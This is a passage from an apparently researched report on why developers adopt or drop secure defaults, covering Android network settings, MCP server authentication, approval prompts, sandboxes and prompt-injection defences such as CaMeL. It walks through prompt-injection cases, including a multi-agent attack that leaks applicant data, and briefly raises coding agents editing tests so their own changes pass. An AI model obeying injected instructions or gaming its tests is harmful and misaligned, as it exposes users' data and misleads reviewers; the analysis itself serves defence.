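Even so, the direction of the effect is hard to doubt, because a program containing the error usually doesn't compile. Android's results also followed the course that the model of ageing code predicts. The randomised experiment with Python encryption libraries found large gains from simpler interfaces, and although it used only short tasks, it had the control groups that Google lacks. Google's results don't show how much another organisation would benefit, however. A start-up whose developers may use any library they like shouldn't expect a fall from 76% to below 20%.

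### When developers switch a default off

Android has a weaker protection, and nobody closely supervises the developers who build apps for it. Since Android 9, released in 2018, apps can't make unencrypted HTTP connections unless their developers allow them. In *Why Eve and Mallory Still Love Android*, Oltrogge, Huaman and colleagues (2021) examined 1,335,322 free apps to see what developers did with this and related settings.

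Their best-known result is that 88.87% of apps with custom network security settings weakened the defaults. Only 99,212 apps, about 7%, had such settings, so the share of all apps that weakened the defaults this way is much smaller. But the figure doesn't count a simpler way to allow HTTP, setting an option in the manifest file that every Android app has. The table covers apps built for Android 9 or later, to which the default applies.

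| Apps built for Android 9 or later | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All | 565,910 | 100% |
| Allow HTTP in the network security settings | 84,060 | 15% |
| Allow HTTP for all connections in the manifest | 174,369 | 31% |

Between 42% and 46% of these apps allow at least some unencrypted connections, depending on how much the two counts overlap. More than half therefore kept the default.

That is a good result compared with apps built for earlier versions of Android, which could use HTTP unless the developer prohibited it. Oltrogge and colleagues' counts imply that fewer than 0.4% of these roughly 770,000 apps used either setting to prohibit it. Some of the others may have used only encrypted connections anyway, and many were probably old or neglected, so the comparison isn't exact. But it suggests that very few developers will turn on an optional protection, while about half will leave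 it alone if it's already on.

An app that allows HTTP may not send anything sensitive over it, so the researchers intercepted the traffic of 40 apps that allowed it. Of the 20 chosen at random, 13 sent user data without encryption. Most of this data was for advertising, tracking and debugging, but a smart home app and a school app sent usernames and passwords. Of the other 20, chosen because they were likely to handle sensitive data, 11 used HTTP, and all 11 exposed login information.

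In 8,935 apps, developers made an exception they didn't need, because the servers concerned already supported encrypted connections. Other developers copied theirs from a library's instructions. The documentation of MoPub, an advertising library, included a snippet that allowed HTTP everywhere except for `example.com`, a placeholder address, and 1,609 apps contained it unchanged. Publishers of secure defaults should therefore check what the makers of popular libraries tell developers to do with those defaults.

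Some developers tried to make their apps safer but entered a full web address in the settings where Android expects only the name of a site. Android ignored those settings in 1,310 apps, which compiled without an error. Other developers used pinning, which makes an app accept only particular certificates. Android's development tool warns developers if they don't list a backup, and some silenced the warning with a dummy value such as a row of As.

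A default protects only the developers who use the part of the system it applies to. Android still lets developers write their own code to check certificates, which they often did badly before the settings file existed. The researchers found vulnerable code of this kind in 5,511 of 15,000 apps, and in some cases it overrides the safer settings.

Android's exception for debugging seems better designed than the others. Developers often need to trust an extra certificate so they can inspect an app's encrypted traffic during testing. Android has a separate section for debugging settings, which have no effect in a released app. More than 10,000 apps used it. Some developers still trusted testing certificates in released apps, but the section meets a common need without making the released app less secure. By contrast, a developer with one old server that can't use encryption can allow unencrypted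 traffic to that server alone or to every address. More apps allowed it for every address (57,123) than for particular sites (34,246).

### MCP servers without authentication

MCP started with the opposite default. Its designers first planned for servers on the user's own computer, where the operating system keeps strangers out. Developers can now also put servers on the internet, where anyone can try to connect, but the protocol's first version did not require authentication for them.

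Two studies have since tested servers on the internet. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way for users to give a program limited access to their accounts without sharing a password. The paper sometimes wrongly calls these servers unauthenticated, but a server without OAuth may still require a fixed token or key. In one of the audit's scans, 106 of 464 servers (23%) let anyone use their tools without credentials. The sample of 414 also excludes servers that rejected every test request, which are presumably better protected.

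*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) checked many more servers (7,973). It found no authentication on 41%, a fixed token or key on 29%, and OAuth on 30%. The two studies found servers in different ways, so it's not surprising that their results differ, but both 23% and 41% are far below 91.8%.

Most of the open servers that Zhou and colleagues sampled at random were tests or demonstrations with nothing sensitive in them. One, however, was a company's internal customer database. Its developers had left out authentication by mistake, and anyone who connected could look up more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. A secure default prevents this sort of error, since nobody had decided to make the database public. On servers that required no credentials, the audit also counted 687 tools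 whose names or descriptions suggest that they run shell commands.

*Exposed by Design* blames the tools more than the developers. According to the paper, the standard command for creating a new MCP server produces one without authentication, and the official software development kits don't require developers to add it before the server goes online. Redis and Elasticsearch once shipped in a similar state, and their makers had to correct it after many people had installed the databases. The paper recommends turning OAuth on by default for every networked server, so that developers have to remove it deliberately.

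Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. The sample included only servers that let new programs register automatically and that the researchers could test from start to finish, so it may not be typical. Automatic registration was the most common weak point, with flaws in 96.6% of the servers. A software kit that only turned OAuth on and left developers to fill in the details would spread partial implementations, so the kit also has to handle registration and the later checks.

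### How an optional safeguard disappears

Technical standards use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks a requirement, SHOULD marks a recommendation that developers may ignore for a good reason, and MAY marks an option. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) sorted the 275 rules in a 2025 version of the MCP specification.

| Type of rule | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
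| MUST, in all circumstances | 59 | 21.5% |
| MUST, in certain circumstances | 78 | 28.4% |
| SHOULD, MAY and similar | 138 | 50.2% |

They describe every rule outside the first row, 78.5% of the total, as optional. That seems too high, because a rule that binds every server on the network isn't optional for a developer who runs one. The 50.2% figure is closer to the usual meaning of "optional".

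The designers had a sensible reason for making so many rules optional. For example, the specification recommends that a server notify the agent's software when its tools change, but some agents have the same tools all the time. If this were compulsory, developers of simple servers would have to write code that they never use.

A safeguard that a standard marks only as SHOULD can be lost without anyone deciding against it. The programmers of a software kit have a long list of features to build and treat the safeguard as one they can leave out. A developer who builds a server with the kit then finds no function for it and may never learn that the specification recommends it. The person who connects an agent to the server has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. If kit programmers include an optional safeguard half of the time, and server developers use it half of the time when it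 is included, only a quarter of the finished servers have it.

Yang and colleagues found the notification about changed tools in the official TypeScript kit but not in the Python one. They warn that a malicious server could change a tool's description without the user noticing, and so give the model new instructions. They are right about the attack, but the notification would be a poor defence because an attacker who controls the server can choose not to send it. A better default would be for the agent's software to compare each description with the version the user approved.

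The study's software flagged 1,270 missing rules across ten official kits. By the study's own estimate, 14% of these were false alarms, which leaves about 1,090. The study also labels 1,265 of the 1,270 as exploitable, which can't be right if more than a hundred are false alarms. The kits' maintainers provided better, more direct evidence when they acknowledged 20 of the 26 randomly chosen problems reported to them.

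A MUST in the specification doesn't guarantee that developers will implement the safeguard either. Since March 2025, MCP has prescribed OAuth for authentication over the network. Yang and colleagues quote this as a MUST, while *Exposed by Design* describes OAuth as optional, but many servers went online without it regardless. Building an agent safety pattern into the most popular software kit and turning it on by default would probably get more developers to use it than a strongly worded requirement in the standard.

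### Approval prompts and sandboxes

The approval prompt is the most visible default for people who use agents. Most open-source agents that run commands have some form of approval, and somewhat fewer have a sandbox. Approval prompts and sandboxes place very different demands on the user.

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 systems and proposals for controlling what an agent may do for its user and compared them with five commercial agents. According to the summary in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), users of the commercial agents often have to choose between the burden of approving actions by hand and letting a language model approve them, with little insight into or control over its decisions.

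A user who approves every action by hand may soon stop reading the requests. Suppose a coding agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful. The user will meet a harmful request about once a month, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Few users would have the patience to read that request as carefully as the first. By then the prompt gives little protection, even though the software still blocks any request the user denies.

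Suppose a sandbox confines 40 of the 50 daily actions to a folder where they can do no damage, so the agent can perform them without asking. The user then has ten requests a day to read, and one in 200 of them is harmful. Because there are fewer requests and a larger share of them are harmful, the user is more likely to read them carefully. A sandbox also works when the agent runs unattended.

The sandbox blocks useful actions along with harmful ones. An agent that can't reach the internet can't install a missing library or read the latest documentation. If the only remedy is to turn the sandbox off, many users will, much as Android developers allowed HTTP everywhere to reach one server. Users have less reason to turn it off if it can allow access to a single website or folder for a single task.

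Letting a model approve an agent's actions saves the most time, but the model can be wrong. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark, AmPermBench, in which automated permission systems missed some cases where an agent exceeded its authority after a deliberately ambiguous request. An attacker may also be able to influence the reviewing model if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent.

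Users can instead write rules in advance, but a rule may not suit the situation when the agent applies it later. Someone who lets an agent edit a folder of drafts might not want it to edit signed contracts in the same folder a month later. Rules also tend to be about technical details such as tools and their inputs, so a user who wants the agent never to contact customers has to work out which tools could do that.

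Researchers are looking for something between constant prompts and none. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) asked 205 people what data they would let an agent use in different situations, and used their answers to design a model that predicts a user's decisions. *Let the Agent Do It?* summarises another study, in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at chosen points during a task instead of only at the end. These studies are mainly about what people want. A model that accurately predicts a user's choices will also reproduce the careless ones, so accuracy alone doesn't make it safe.

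Developers can't judge a permission default only by how often users click "approve", because a high approval rate could mean that the agent makes sensible requests or that nobody is reading them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* compares three ways of setting permissions by whether the agent still completes the necessary actions, whether the system blocks those that go too far, how many prompts appear and how much of the user's time they take. Users are likely to switch off a default that blocks overreach well but also stops necessary actions, prompts them often and takes up too much of their time.

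### An agent pattern as a library

An agent framework could build in the Dual LLM pattern with a similar approach to the strict database function. It would define a type such as `UntrustedText`, which every function that reads emails, attachments or web pages would return. The function that calls the privileged model would reject this type and accept only the developer's instructions and labels such as $VAR. A developer who tried to pass an email to the privileged model would get an error message, ideally with a working example of the right way to do it.

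This design would prevent the most obvious partial implementation, in which the quarantined model's summary reaches the privileged model as ordinary text. It would also cover an attachment feature that somebody adds later, if it uses the framework's function for reading attachments. A developer who writes a new reading function could return plain text by mistake. In Python, the framework would have to check the type at runtime, because the language doesn't enforce type hints. A determined developer could still convert the value. Google's approach has the same limit, and Kern assumes that reviewers will catch deliberate evasion.

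Only some protections for agents can work this way. Krakauer and Schaad judge a control by whether a developer can write a test that proves it works, and whether an attacker can get past it without exploiting a bug. A check that rejects expired login tokens does well on both counts, but a filter for suspicious phrases does badly because an attacker can reword the phrase. In their case study of a company's file transfer server, the testable controls worked as they had predicted, but those that depended on how the model interprets text did not. The type check is a testable control, although the quarantined model can still give a wrong answer.

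A web framework can convert any comment into a harmless form and still display it, so its users lose nothing. No such conversion exists for a language model, so an agent framework can protect the privileged model only by withholding the text. As with the pattern itself, the loss is greatest for a coding agent, whose developers would probably remove the restriction in the first week. A better default would apply the pattern to tools that read messages from strangers and let developers make exceptions one tool at a time.

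## Automatic checks, platform rules and legal duties

Developers can switch off a secure default or write code that bypasses it, but either change is usually visible in the source code, where an automatic check can catch it before it reaches users. A platform can also refuse the code, and a government can fine the company that sells it. These measures can affect developers who have never opened a pattern catalog, if somebody has turned the pattern into a rule that software, a platform or a regulator can apply.

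### The same analysis delivered two ways

Static analysis tools check a program's source code for errors without running the program. Facebook's experience with one of them, Infer, suggests that the timing of a warning can matter as much as its accuracy.

*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) describes how Facebook first ran Infer once a night on all the code of its Android app. The Infer team reviewed the results by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the developers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers fixed almost none, even though the team believed that fewer than 20% of the reports were false alarms.

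The team then set Infer to run whenever a developer submitted a change for review and to post its warnings next to the human reviewers' comments. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues after this change, although the analysis and its false alarm rate were the same.

During code review, Facebook's developers are already thinking about the code that a warning concerns. A nightly report about unrelated code forces them to stop what they are doing and work out how that code behaves. It can also go to the wrong person, because whoever wrote the code may have left the company. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), warnings about merged code usually arrive as tasks, and one engineer can easily have hundreds of tasks waiting.

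This was not a controlled experiment. During review, Infer normally reports only problems that the new change introduces, while the nightly list covered existing code, which developers may reasonably hesitate to touch if it seems to work. The nightly sample was also small, but that can't explain the gap. If developers had fixed one issue out of 20, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the fix rate would be only about 25%.

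Facebook's Zoncolan tool follows data from an untrusted source, such as a web form, to places where it could do harm, such as a database query. Its warnings about a new change go to a security engineer on call, who comments on the change if necessary. This spares other developers many false alarms, so the tool can report more doubtful cases and miss fewer real bugs. At the time, Zoncolan detected 43.3% of the company's severe security bugs, more than either manual security reviews or reports from outsiders.

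A tool of this kind could check part of the Dual LLM pattern. The developer would mark the functions that read emails and attachments as untrusted sources, and the privileged model's context as a place their text must not reach. The tool would warn about any route from one to the other. It would have to follow the text across functions, since over half of Facebook's 2017 fixes in some categories, including security, were for bugs that spanned several functions. Like the `UntrustedText` type, the tool would miss a new function that reads emails or attachments if nobody had marked it.

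### False alarms, silenced warnings and weak tests

Distefano and colleagues warn that false alarms make developers indifferent to all alarms. Sometimes a simple change can reduce them. According to the summary of a talk at PLDI (2022), a programming languages conference, a security engineer raised the signal-to-noise ratio of SQL injection warnings from 20% to 70% by adding one filter, based on whether the data had passed through an integer. If these percentages are the share of warnings that were real, false alarms fell from four to about 0.4 per real problem.

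Facebook found it too slow to judge whether every warning was correct, so it mainly tracks how often developers act on them. During review, a warning counts as acted on if the developer changes the code and the warning goes away. But a warning can go away while the problem remains. Android developers, for example, silenced a warning about missing backup certificates by entering a row of As. A team that checks for an agent pattern should therefore keep a list of every exception and the reason for it, and have a second person approve additions.

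Tests can create false confidence too, especially when a coding agent writes both the code and its tests. In *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*, Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 1,293 security-related changes by coding agents and found that 755 of them (58%) included work on tests. If an agent wrongly treats the quarantined model's summary as safe for the privileged model to read, it may well write a test that passes only if the privileged model receives the summary. Reusable tests from the catalog would help, as long as the agent can't edit them to make its own change pass.

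### Blocking secrets before they become public

GitHub's push protection is one of the few automatic blocks with public evidence from before and after it became the default. Developers often leave secrets (passwords, keys or tokens that give access to a service) in their code by accident, and anyone can copy them from a public repository. Push protection scans code as a developer uploads it and stops the upload if it recognises a secret. The developer can then remove the secret or bypass the block.

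GitHub first offered push protection to paying customers in April 2022. GitHub's *Push protection is generally available and free for all public repositories* (2023) reports that it prevented 17,000 potential leaks over the next year or so. All users could turn it on from August 2023. In February 2024, GitHub made it the default for every upload to a public repository, as announced in *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024). GitHub says that by 2025 the default had blocked "millions of secrets", over a hundred times the earlier figure.

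Not all of that increase can be attributed to the default, because the first figure covers only paying customers and the second covers everyone who uploads public code. A count from the months when the protection was available to everyone but optional would be a fairer comparison.

Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) gives a better idea of the effect. The company, which makes a competing scanner, searched an August 2025 snapshot of 224 million public repositories and in July 2026 tested the secrets it found. It estimates that push protection roughly halved the rate at which recognised types of secret reach public code. However, 51.8% of the 543,699 secrets that still worked were of types that push protection doesn't recognise. Developers uploaded just under 200,000 of the working secrets after push protection became the default.

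The search covered only secrets that were still in the code and still worked, so it left out leaks that somebody had already dealt with. If owners deal with some types of leak faster than others, the estimate could be inaccurate. If it is accurate, a block that applies to half of all leaks and prevents half of those reduces the total by a quarter. That is a worthwhile gain from changing one default, though much smaller than a reader might expect from the phrase "millions of secrets".

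Bypasses may account for some of the remaining leaks. GitHub's 2025 account includes the number of blocked secrets but no bypass rate, so some of those secrets may have become public a moment later. Repository owners may not find out, because according to GitHub's *About push protection*, bypassing the default protection creates no alert unless the repository's own protection is turned on, and that is off by default.

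The total number of leaks has kept growing. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), from another company that sells secret detection, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025, up 34% in a year. Commits rose 43%, so the number of secrets per commit fell by about 6%. Blocking new leaks doesn't fix old ones, and 64% of the valid secrets that GitGuardian found from 2022 still worked in January 2026.

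GitHub had more than 20,000 alerts to clear in its own 15,000 repositories. It first turned on push protection everywhere and prevented teams from opting out, so that the backlog would not grow faster than staff could clear it. A company introducing an agent pattern could likewise apply a check to all new changes before repairing its older agents.

Push protection began with secrets that are easy to identify, such as keys whose format was agreed with the issuing service. This kept false alarms low, which is important for a tool that interrupts everyone by default, but it missed ordinary passwords, which can look like any other text. In October 2026 GitHub added an AI model to detect such passwords, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*. Ozturkler and Fu (2026), in *GitHub’s model for secret detection*, describe a classifier that also uses the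 surrounding code, and report that it cut median scanning time by 86%.

Some faults in agent projects, such as a disabled sandbox, are easy to recognise, and a platform could block them with few false alarms. Blocking every email assistant that lacks a quarantined model would be much harder, because the check would first have to identify the program as an email assistant and determine which text it treats as trusted.

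Coding agents make such blocks more important. GitGuardian found secrets in 3.2% of public commits co-written by Claude Code, compared with 1.5% of all commits, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets* (2026). The agent may not be the cause of the higher rate, since people may use it for larger changes or for projects that need more keys.

GitHub now has two further checks that apply to agents' work. The first lets coding agents scan code for secrets through GitHub's MCP server before they commit it, but it helps only if the agent runs the scan. GitHub (2026) opened it as a public preview in March 2026 and made it generally available in May. GitHub's *Block pull requests with exposed secrets from merging* (2026) describes the second, a rule that applies whether or not the agent runs a scan. If a repository's owners turn it on, nobody without special permission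 can merge a change until a scan has finished and someone has resolved every alert about a secret in it.

### How closely people review agents' changes

Many teams rely on human reviewers to catch what automatic checks miss. Siddiq and colleagues studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, including Codex, Copilot and Claude Code, in 2,807 GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. The pull requests date from late 2024 to the third quarter of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for words such as "password" and "vulnerability", then read the 2,598 matches and kept the 1,293 that were about security.

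Reviewers appear to be much more careful with security. They merged 61.5% of closed security-related requests, compared with 77.3% of other closed requests. Security requests stayed open for a median of 3.92 hours, compared with 0.11 hours (under seven minutes) for the others. They also received more comments, averaging 2.5 compared with 1.0.

Most of the difference in merge rates disappears after controlling for the size of the request, which the researchers roughly estimated from the length of the description.

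| Length of description | Security requests merged | Other requests merged |
|---|---|---|
| Under 36 words | 86.4% of 125 | 84.6% of 10,175 |
| 36 to 69 words | 86.3% of 153 | 84.1% of 11,220 |
| Over 69 words | 53.4% of 852 | 60.2% of 8,759 |
| All | 61.5% of 1,130 | 77.3% of 30,154 |

Three-quarters of the security requests had long descriptions, and reviewers reject requests with long descriptions more often, whatever they are about. If the other requests had had the same mix of lengths, reviewers would have merged about 66% of them, and the gap would have been 4.6 percentage points instead of 15.8. Length may explain some of the remaining gap too, because the longest group has no upper limit and security requests had much longer descriptions on average.

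Siddiq and colleagues also compared the agents' requests with 634 security requests that people wrote in some of the same repositories. Reviewers merged 79.2% of these, 4.3 points below the rate for people's other requests. The researchers conclude that security lowers the merge rate 3.7 times as much for agents as for people, but they used the agents' unadjusted gap of 15.8 points. The agents' adjusted gap is about the same as the gap for people, which isn't adjusted for size. The data are therefore weak evidence that reviewers are especially strict about security when an agent wrote the code.

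Many changes appear to get very little review. Requests with short or medium descriptions typically closed within minutes, whether or not they concerned security. For Codex, which wrote nearly two-thirds of all the requests, the median time to close was about four minutes for security requests and about one minute for others. Developers start Codex themselves, so some may have read the code before the request was opened, but a minute isn't long enough for a second person to trace where untrusted text goes.

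The changes most likely to damage a safety pattern may also get the least attention. Thunderbird's developers accidentally removed calls that kept websites apart while fixing an unrelated defect. A request like that probably wouldn't mention security, so it would fall into the group that typically closes in under seven minutes. One line of configuration can turn off a sandbox, yet among the security requests, changes to configuration and compliance settings closed in a median of 52 minutes, compared with almost ten hours for new security features.

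The study did not test the code, so it doesn't show whether merged requests were secure or rejected ones were faulty. It also ended before agents' share of pull requests rose above 40%. Meanwhile, maintainers have more known vulnerabilities to deal with. *Agents on the Patch Path* (Segal, Segal et al., 2026) found 10,492 reviewed security advisories on GitHub from 2026 up to late September, compared with fewer than 3,700 in each of the previous three years. It found signs of coding agents in the fixes or repositories behind 469 advisories, 249 of them rated high or critical.

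Reviewers may not notice when a pattern is missing. It is safer to have a test that fails when untrusted text reaches the privileged model, and to require a named person to approve any change to the few files that keep the two models apart. Reviewers can then spend their time on questions a test can't settle, such as whether a new data source is trustworthy.

### Admission rules for MCP servers and skills

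A registry is a directory where users find MCP servers or skills to add to their agents. Its operator can refuse to list unsafe ones, and so has some power over developers who would ignore advice.

Some admission rules check only who the publisher is. The official MCP registry, which opened as a preview in September 2025, requires publishers to prove that they control the name they use, for example through a GitHub account or a web domain. This makes it harder for a scammer to pose as a well-known company. The registry leaves security scanning to the services that host the code and to other directories, so the company itself can still list a server with no authentication.

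Other rules concern the content of what developers submit. ClawHub, the directory of skills for the OpenClaw agent, began scanning submissions with the malware service VirusTotal in February 2026, after researchers had found hundreds of malicious skills there. OpenClaw cautioned that the scan would not catch everything. A harmful skill may consist only of written instructions, with no malicious code for a scanner to recognise.

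There is little public evidence that either kind of rule has made agents safer. Useful evidence would be a fall in the share of listed servers that let strangers use their tools, compared with servers outside the registry. Zhou and colleagues' figure of 41% without authentication could serve as a rough baseline. A count of rejected skills would not be enough, because an attacker can reword a skill and resubmit it, and a strict scanner may also reject harmless ones.

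Admission rules also have two gaps. The operator of a remote server can change its tools or their descriptions after the registry has approved it, so a single check at admission isn't enough. And users can usually connect an agent to a server by entering its address, without going through a registry. A company can close the second gap for its own staff by allowing connections only to servers on an approved list.

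### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers to assess the security risks of each product with digital elements and, where applicable, supply it with a secure default configuration. These products are hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. The only exception to the secure default is for a product tailor-made for a business customer who agrees to something else.

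The regulation, as adopted in 2024, takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 10 December 2024 | The regulation enters into force |
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents |
| 11 December 2027 | The remaining duties apply, including secure default configuration |

The duty to supply secure defaults was therefore not yet binding in 2026, and it is too early to look for its effect on code. It covers products sold before December 2027 only if the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. Once the duty applies, breaking the main security requirements can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

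A company that sells a coding agent for customers to install would probably have to comply with the regulation. Volunteers who publish a free agent outside any commercial activity would not, but a company that builds their code into a product is responsible for that product. An agent offered only as an online service may also fall outside the regulation, depending on whether it is part of a product.

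The law doesn't name any agent safety pattern, so one manufacturer might interpret "secure by default" as a sandbox with no internet access, and another as an approval prompt. For most products, manufacturers may assess their own compliance and document it in a technical file and a declaration. These documents show that the company considered the risks and can help a regulator after an incident, but they aren't evidence that the agent resists prompt injection, which would require testing the finished product with attacks.

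### The CISA pledge and official guidance on agents

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched its voluntary Secure by Design pledge with 68 software companies. GovCIO's *68 Software Firms Sign CISA's Secure-by-Design Pledge* lists its seven goals, which include using multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) more widely, eliminating default passwords and reducing whole classes of vulnerabilities. The companies had a year to show progress.

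Companies could choose how to show progress. CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge* suggests publishing how many products have default passwords over time, which directly measures a default. It also lets each company pick one or more classes of vulnerability, such as SQL injection, to reduce over the year, so a company could easily choose a class that was already in decline.

CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* collects reports from companies that signed its Secure by Design pledge. Amazon Web Services reported extending its requirements for multi-factor authentication and adding passkeys, which let users sign in without typing a password. Cloudflare reported on automatic audit logs and on reducing classes of vulnerability, and Fortinet on its progress across the pledge. Requiring multi-factor authentication changes a product in a way customers can verify. But the companies were reporting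 on themselves, those with no progress to report had little reason to publish, and many of the changes might have happened without the pledge. Finding out whether the pledge made software safer would require comparing signatories with similar companies that didn't sign, before and after 2024.

Official guidance on agents is newer and also voluntary. In January 2026, Singapore published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access to tools and data, and to decide in advance which actions need a person's approval. That month, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, asked for public comment on how to secure agents.

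If a customer writes a voluntary framework into a contract, the supplier has a duty to that customer to follow it. The wording matters as much as it did for the freelancers who were asked to store passwords securely. A supplier could meet a requirement for "appropriate human oversight" with a prompt that users approve without reading. If the contract instead requires that no text from an incoming email can trigger a payment, the customer can test this before accepting the software.

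## Predicting, planning and measuring the uptake of an agent safety pattern

Without studies that link agent catalogs to later changes in code, forecasts for agent safety patterns have to be inferences from conventional software and from tests of the patterns themselves. Four features probably decide how far a pattern gets along the uptake chain:

- how much usefulness the agent loses, which affects whether developers choose the pattern;
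- whether one component can carry it, which affects whether they implement it fully;
- whether a test can detect its absence, which affects whether they keep it;
- whether it covers every route to the danger, which affects whether it stops attacks.

### What CaMeL costs in usefulness

CaMeL, the system in which a model writes a complete program before the agent reads untrusted data, has the most evidence on how much usefulness is lost. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of the original paper, *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it was designed to stop succeeded. It processed nearly three times as much text as the undefended agent, which makes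 it more expensive to run.

Many developers might accept that loss, but later tests found much larger losses. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on 60 tasks in which an agent can't know all the steps in advance. For example, a checkout page may tell the agent to log in first, and the login code then arrives by email. The table shows some of the results with GPT-4o.

| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
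|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks untrusted text for the model | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, which filters suspicious text | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| DRIFT, which plans first and then checks any changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent, which limits the tools an agent may use | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDyn but completed no tasks, because its program can't respond to steps the agent discovers later. Only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require such replanning, so a defence that sticks to its first plan does well there. AgentDyn consists entirely of these tasks, and Li and colleagues also told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation. CaMeL's 0% on AgentDyn is therefore close to a worst case, and its 77% on AgentDojo may be close to a best case. A developer could estimate how many tasks a product would fail to complete by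 reading a hundred recent requests and counting those in which the next step depended on what the agent had just read.

CaMeL seems to reduce task completion less when agents use better models. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested it on teams of agents with five different models. On one benchmark, it lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies an average drop of about 27 points for the other three.

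The visible benefit also shrinks. On their second benchmark, without CaMeL, none of the 949 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.5, and only 1.5% succeeded against Fable 5. A developer who ran this test would see CaMeL's drawbacks and almost no gain. The test may understate the gain, because its attacks were fixed in advance. Narisetty and colleagues cite a study of twelve older defences, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Once attackers adapted to them, most of these defences failed more than 90% of the time.

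*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports a similar result from a small test. A recent model resisted all the selected attacks from an existing benchmark, but 17.5% of newly written ones succeeded. CaMeL reduced this to 2.5% but completed 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, let through 7.5% of the attacks and completed 90% of the tasks. These percentages fit a test of 40 cases, in which CaMeL would have missed one attack and PromptArmor three. Most product teams would probably choose PromptArmor, although it offers no guarantee against an attacker who has studied it.

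### Components, tests and routes

A pattern that fits into one component is easier to add to an existing agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, developers have to rewrite an agent to use CaMeL. Progent is easier to install because it can run as a proxy between an existing agent and its tools, where it checks each call. In the researchers' own test with a small model, Progent cut successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

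Developers can test whether an agent needs approval to send email by refusing approval and seeing whether the email is still sent. The same test can't confirm that a rule in the prompt works, because a model that follows the rule in one run may ignore it in a later one. Developers are therefore more likely to notice when they have broken a software check than when they have broken a prompt rule.

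Routes are the hardest of the four features to get right, even for specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a team of three agents, each using CaMeL. One searched a database, one sent notifications, and an orchestrator gave the other two their instructions. The user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack, and an attacker had hidden an instruction in the database.

The first two steps went as planned because the hidden instruction reached neither the database agent's planning model nor the orchestrator's. But the orchestrator's program then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats everything in a request as trusted. The notification agent followed the attacker's instruction and also emailed the applicants' details to an outside address. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL on the researchers' second benchmark used this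 gap between agents. No attack on the benchmark succeeded after they closed the gap by passing data separately from instructions and having the software reject any instruction that contains tool output.

### Predictions for five patterns

The predictions in this table are inferences from the four features. Nobody has measured them.

| Pattern | Usefulness lost | Fits in one component | Main gap in its routes | Expected uptake |
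|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox for shell commands | Little, if users can allow exceptions | Yes | Remote services that the agent may call | High |
| Approval before sending data | Some, depending on the number of prompts | Yes, if all outgoing data passes through it | Tools that developers add later | Moderate, or high as a default |
| Action-selector | None for a fixed menu, a lot for a general assistant | Yes | Few | High in simple chatbots, low elsewhere |
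| Dual LLM | Some for an email assistant, a lot for a coding agent | Partly | Text that passes between agents | Low, unless frameworks supply it |
| CaMeL | A lot when tasks need replanning | No | Text that passes between agents | Low |

A test could detect the absence of any of the five patterns, so this criterion doesn't distinguish between them. It would count against patterns that rely on wording in a prompt.

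Repeating Dai and colleagues' survey of 157 agent projects would be one way to check the predictions. The predictions would be wrong if, for example, Dual LLM had become as common as sandboxing without any major framework including it.

### How agents differ from older software

Evidence from conventional software may overstate or understate how widely agent developers will adopt a pattern. Agent developers can build on a ready-made framework that runs the loop of model output and tool calls. If a few frameworks supply this loop for most agents, changing a default in one of them could reach developers whom no catalog would reach. It is hard to estimate how many, because companies keep much of the code private.

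Models also write much of the code, and they tend to copy what is already in a project. An example in a popular starter project, whether correct or faulty, may therefore spread faster than any earlier pattern did.

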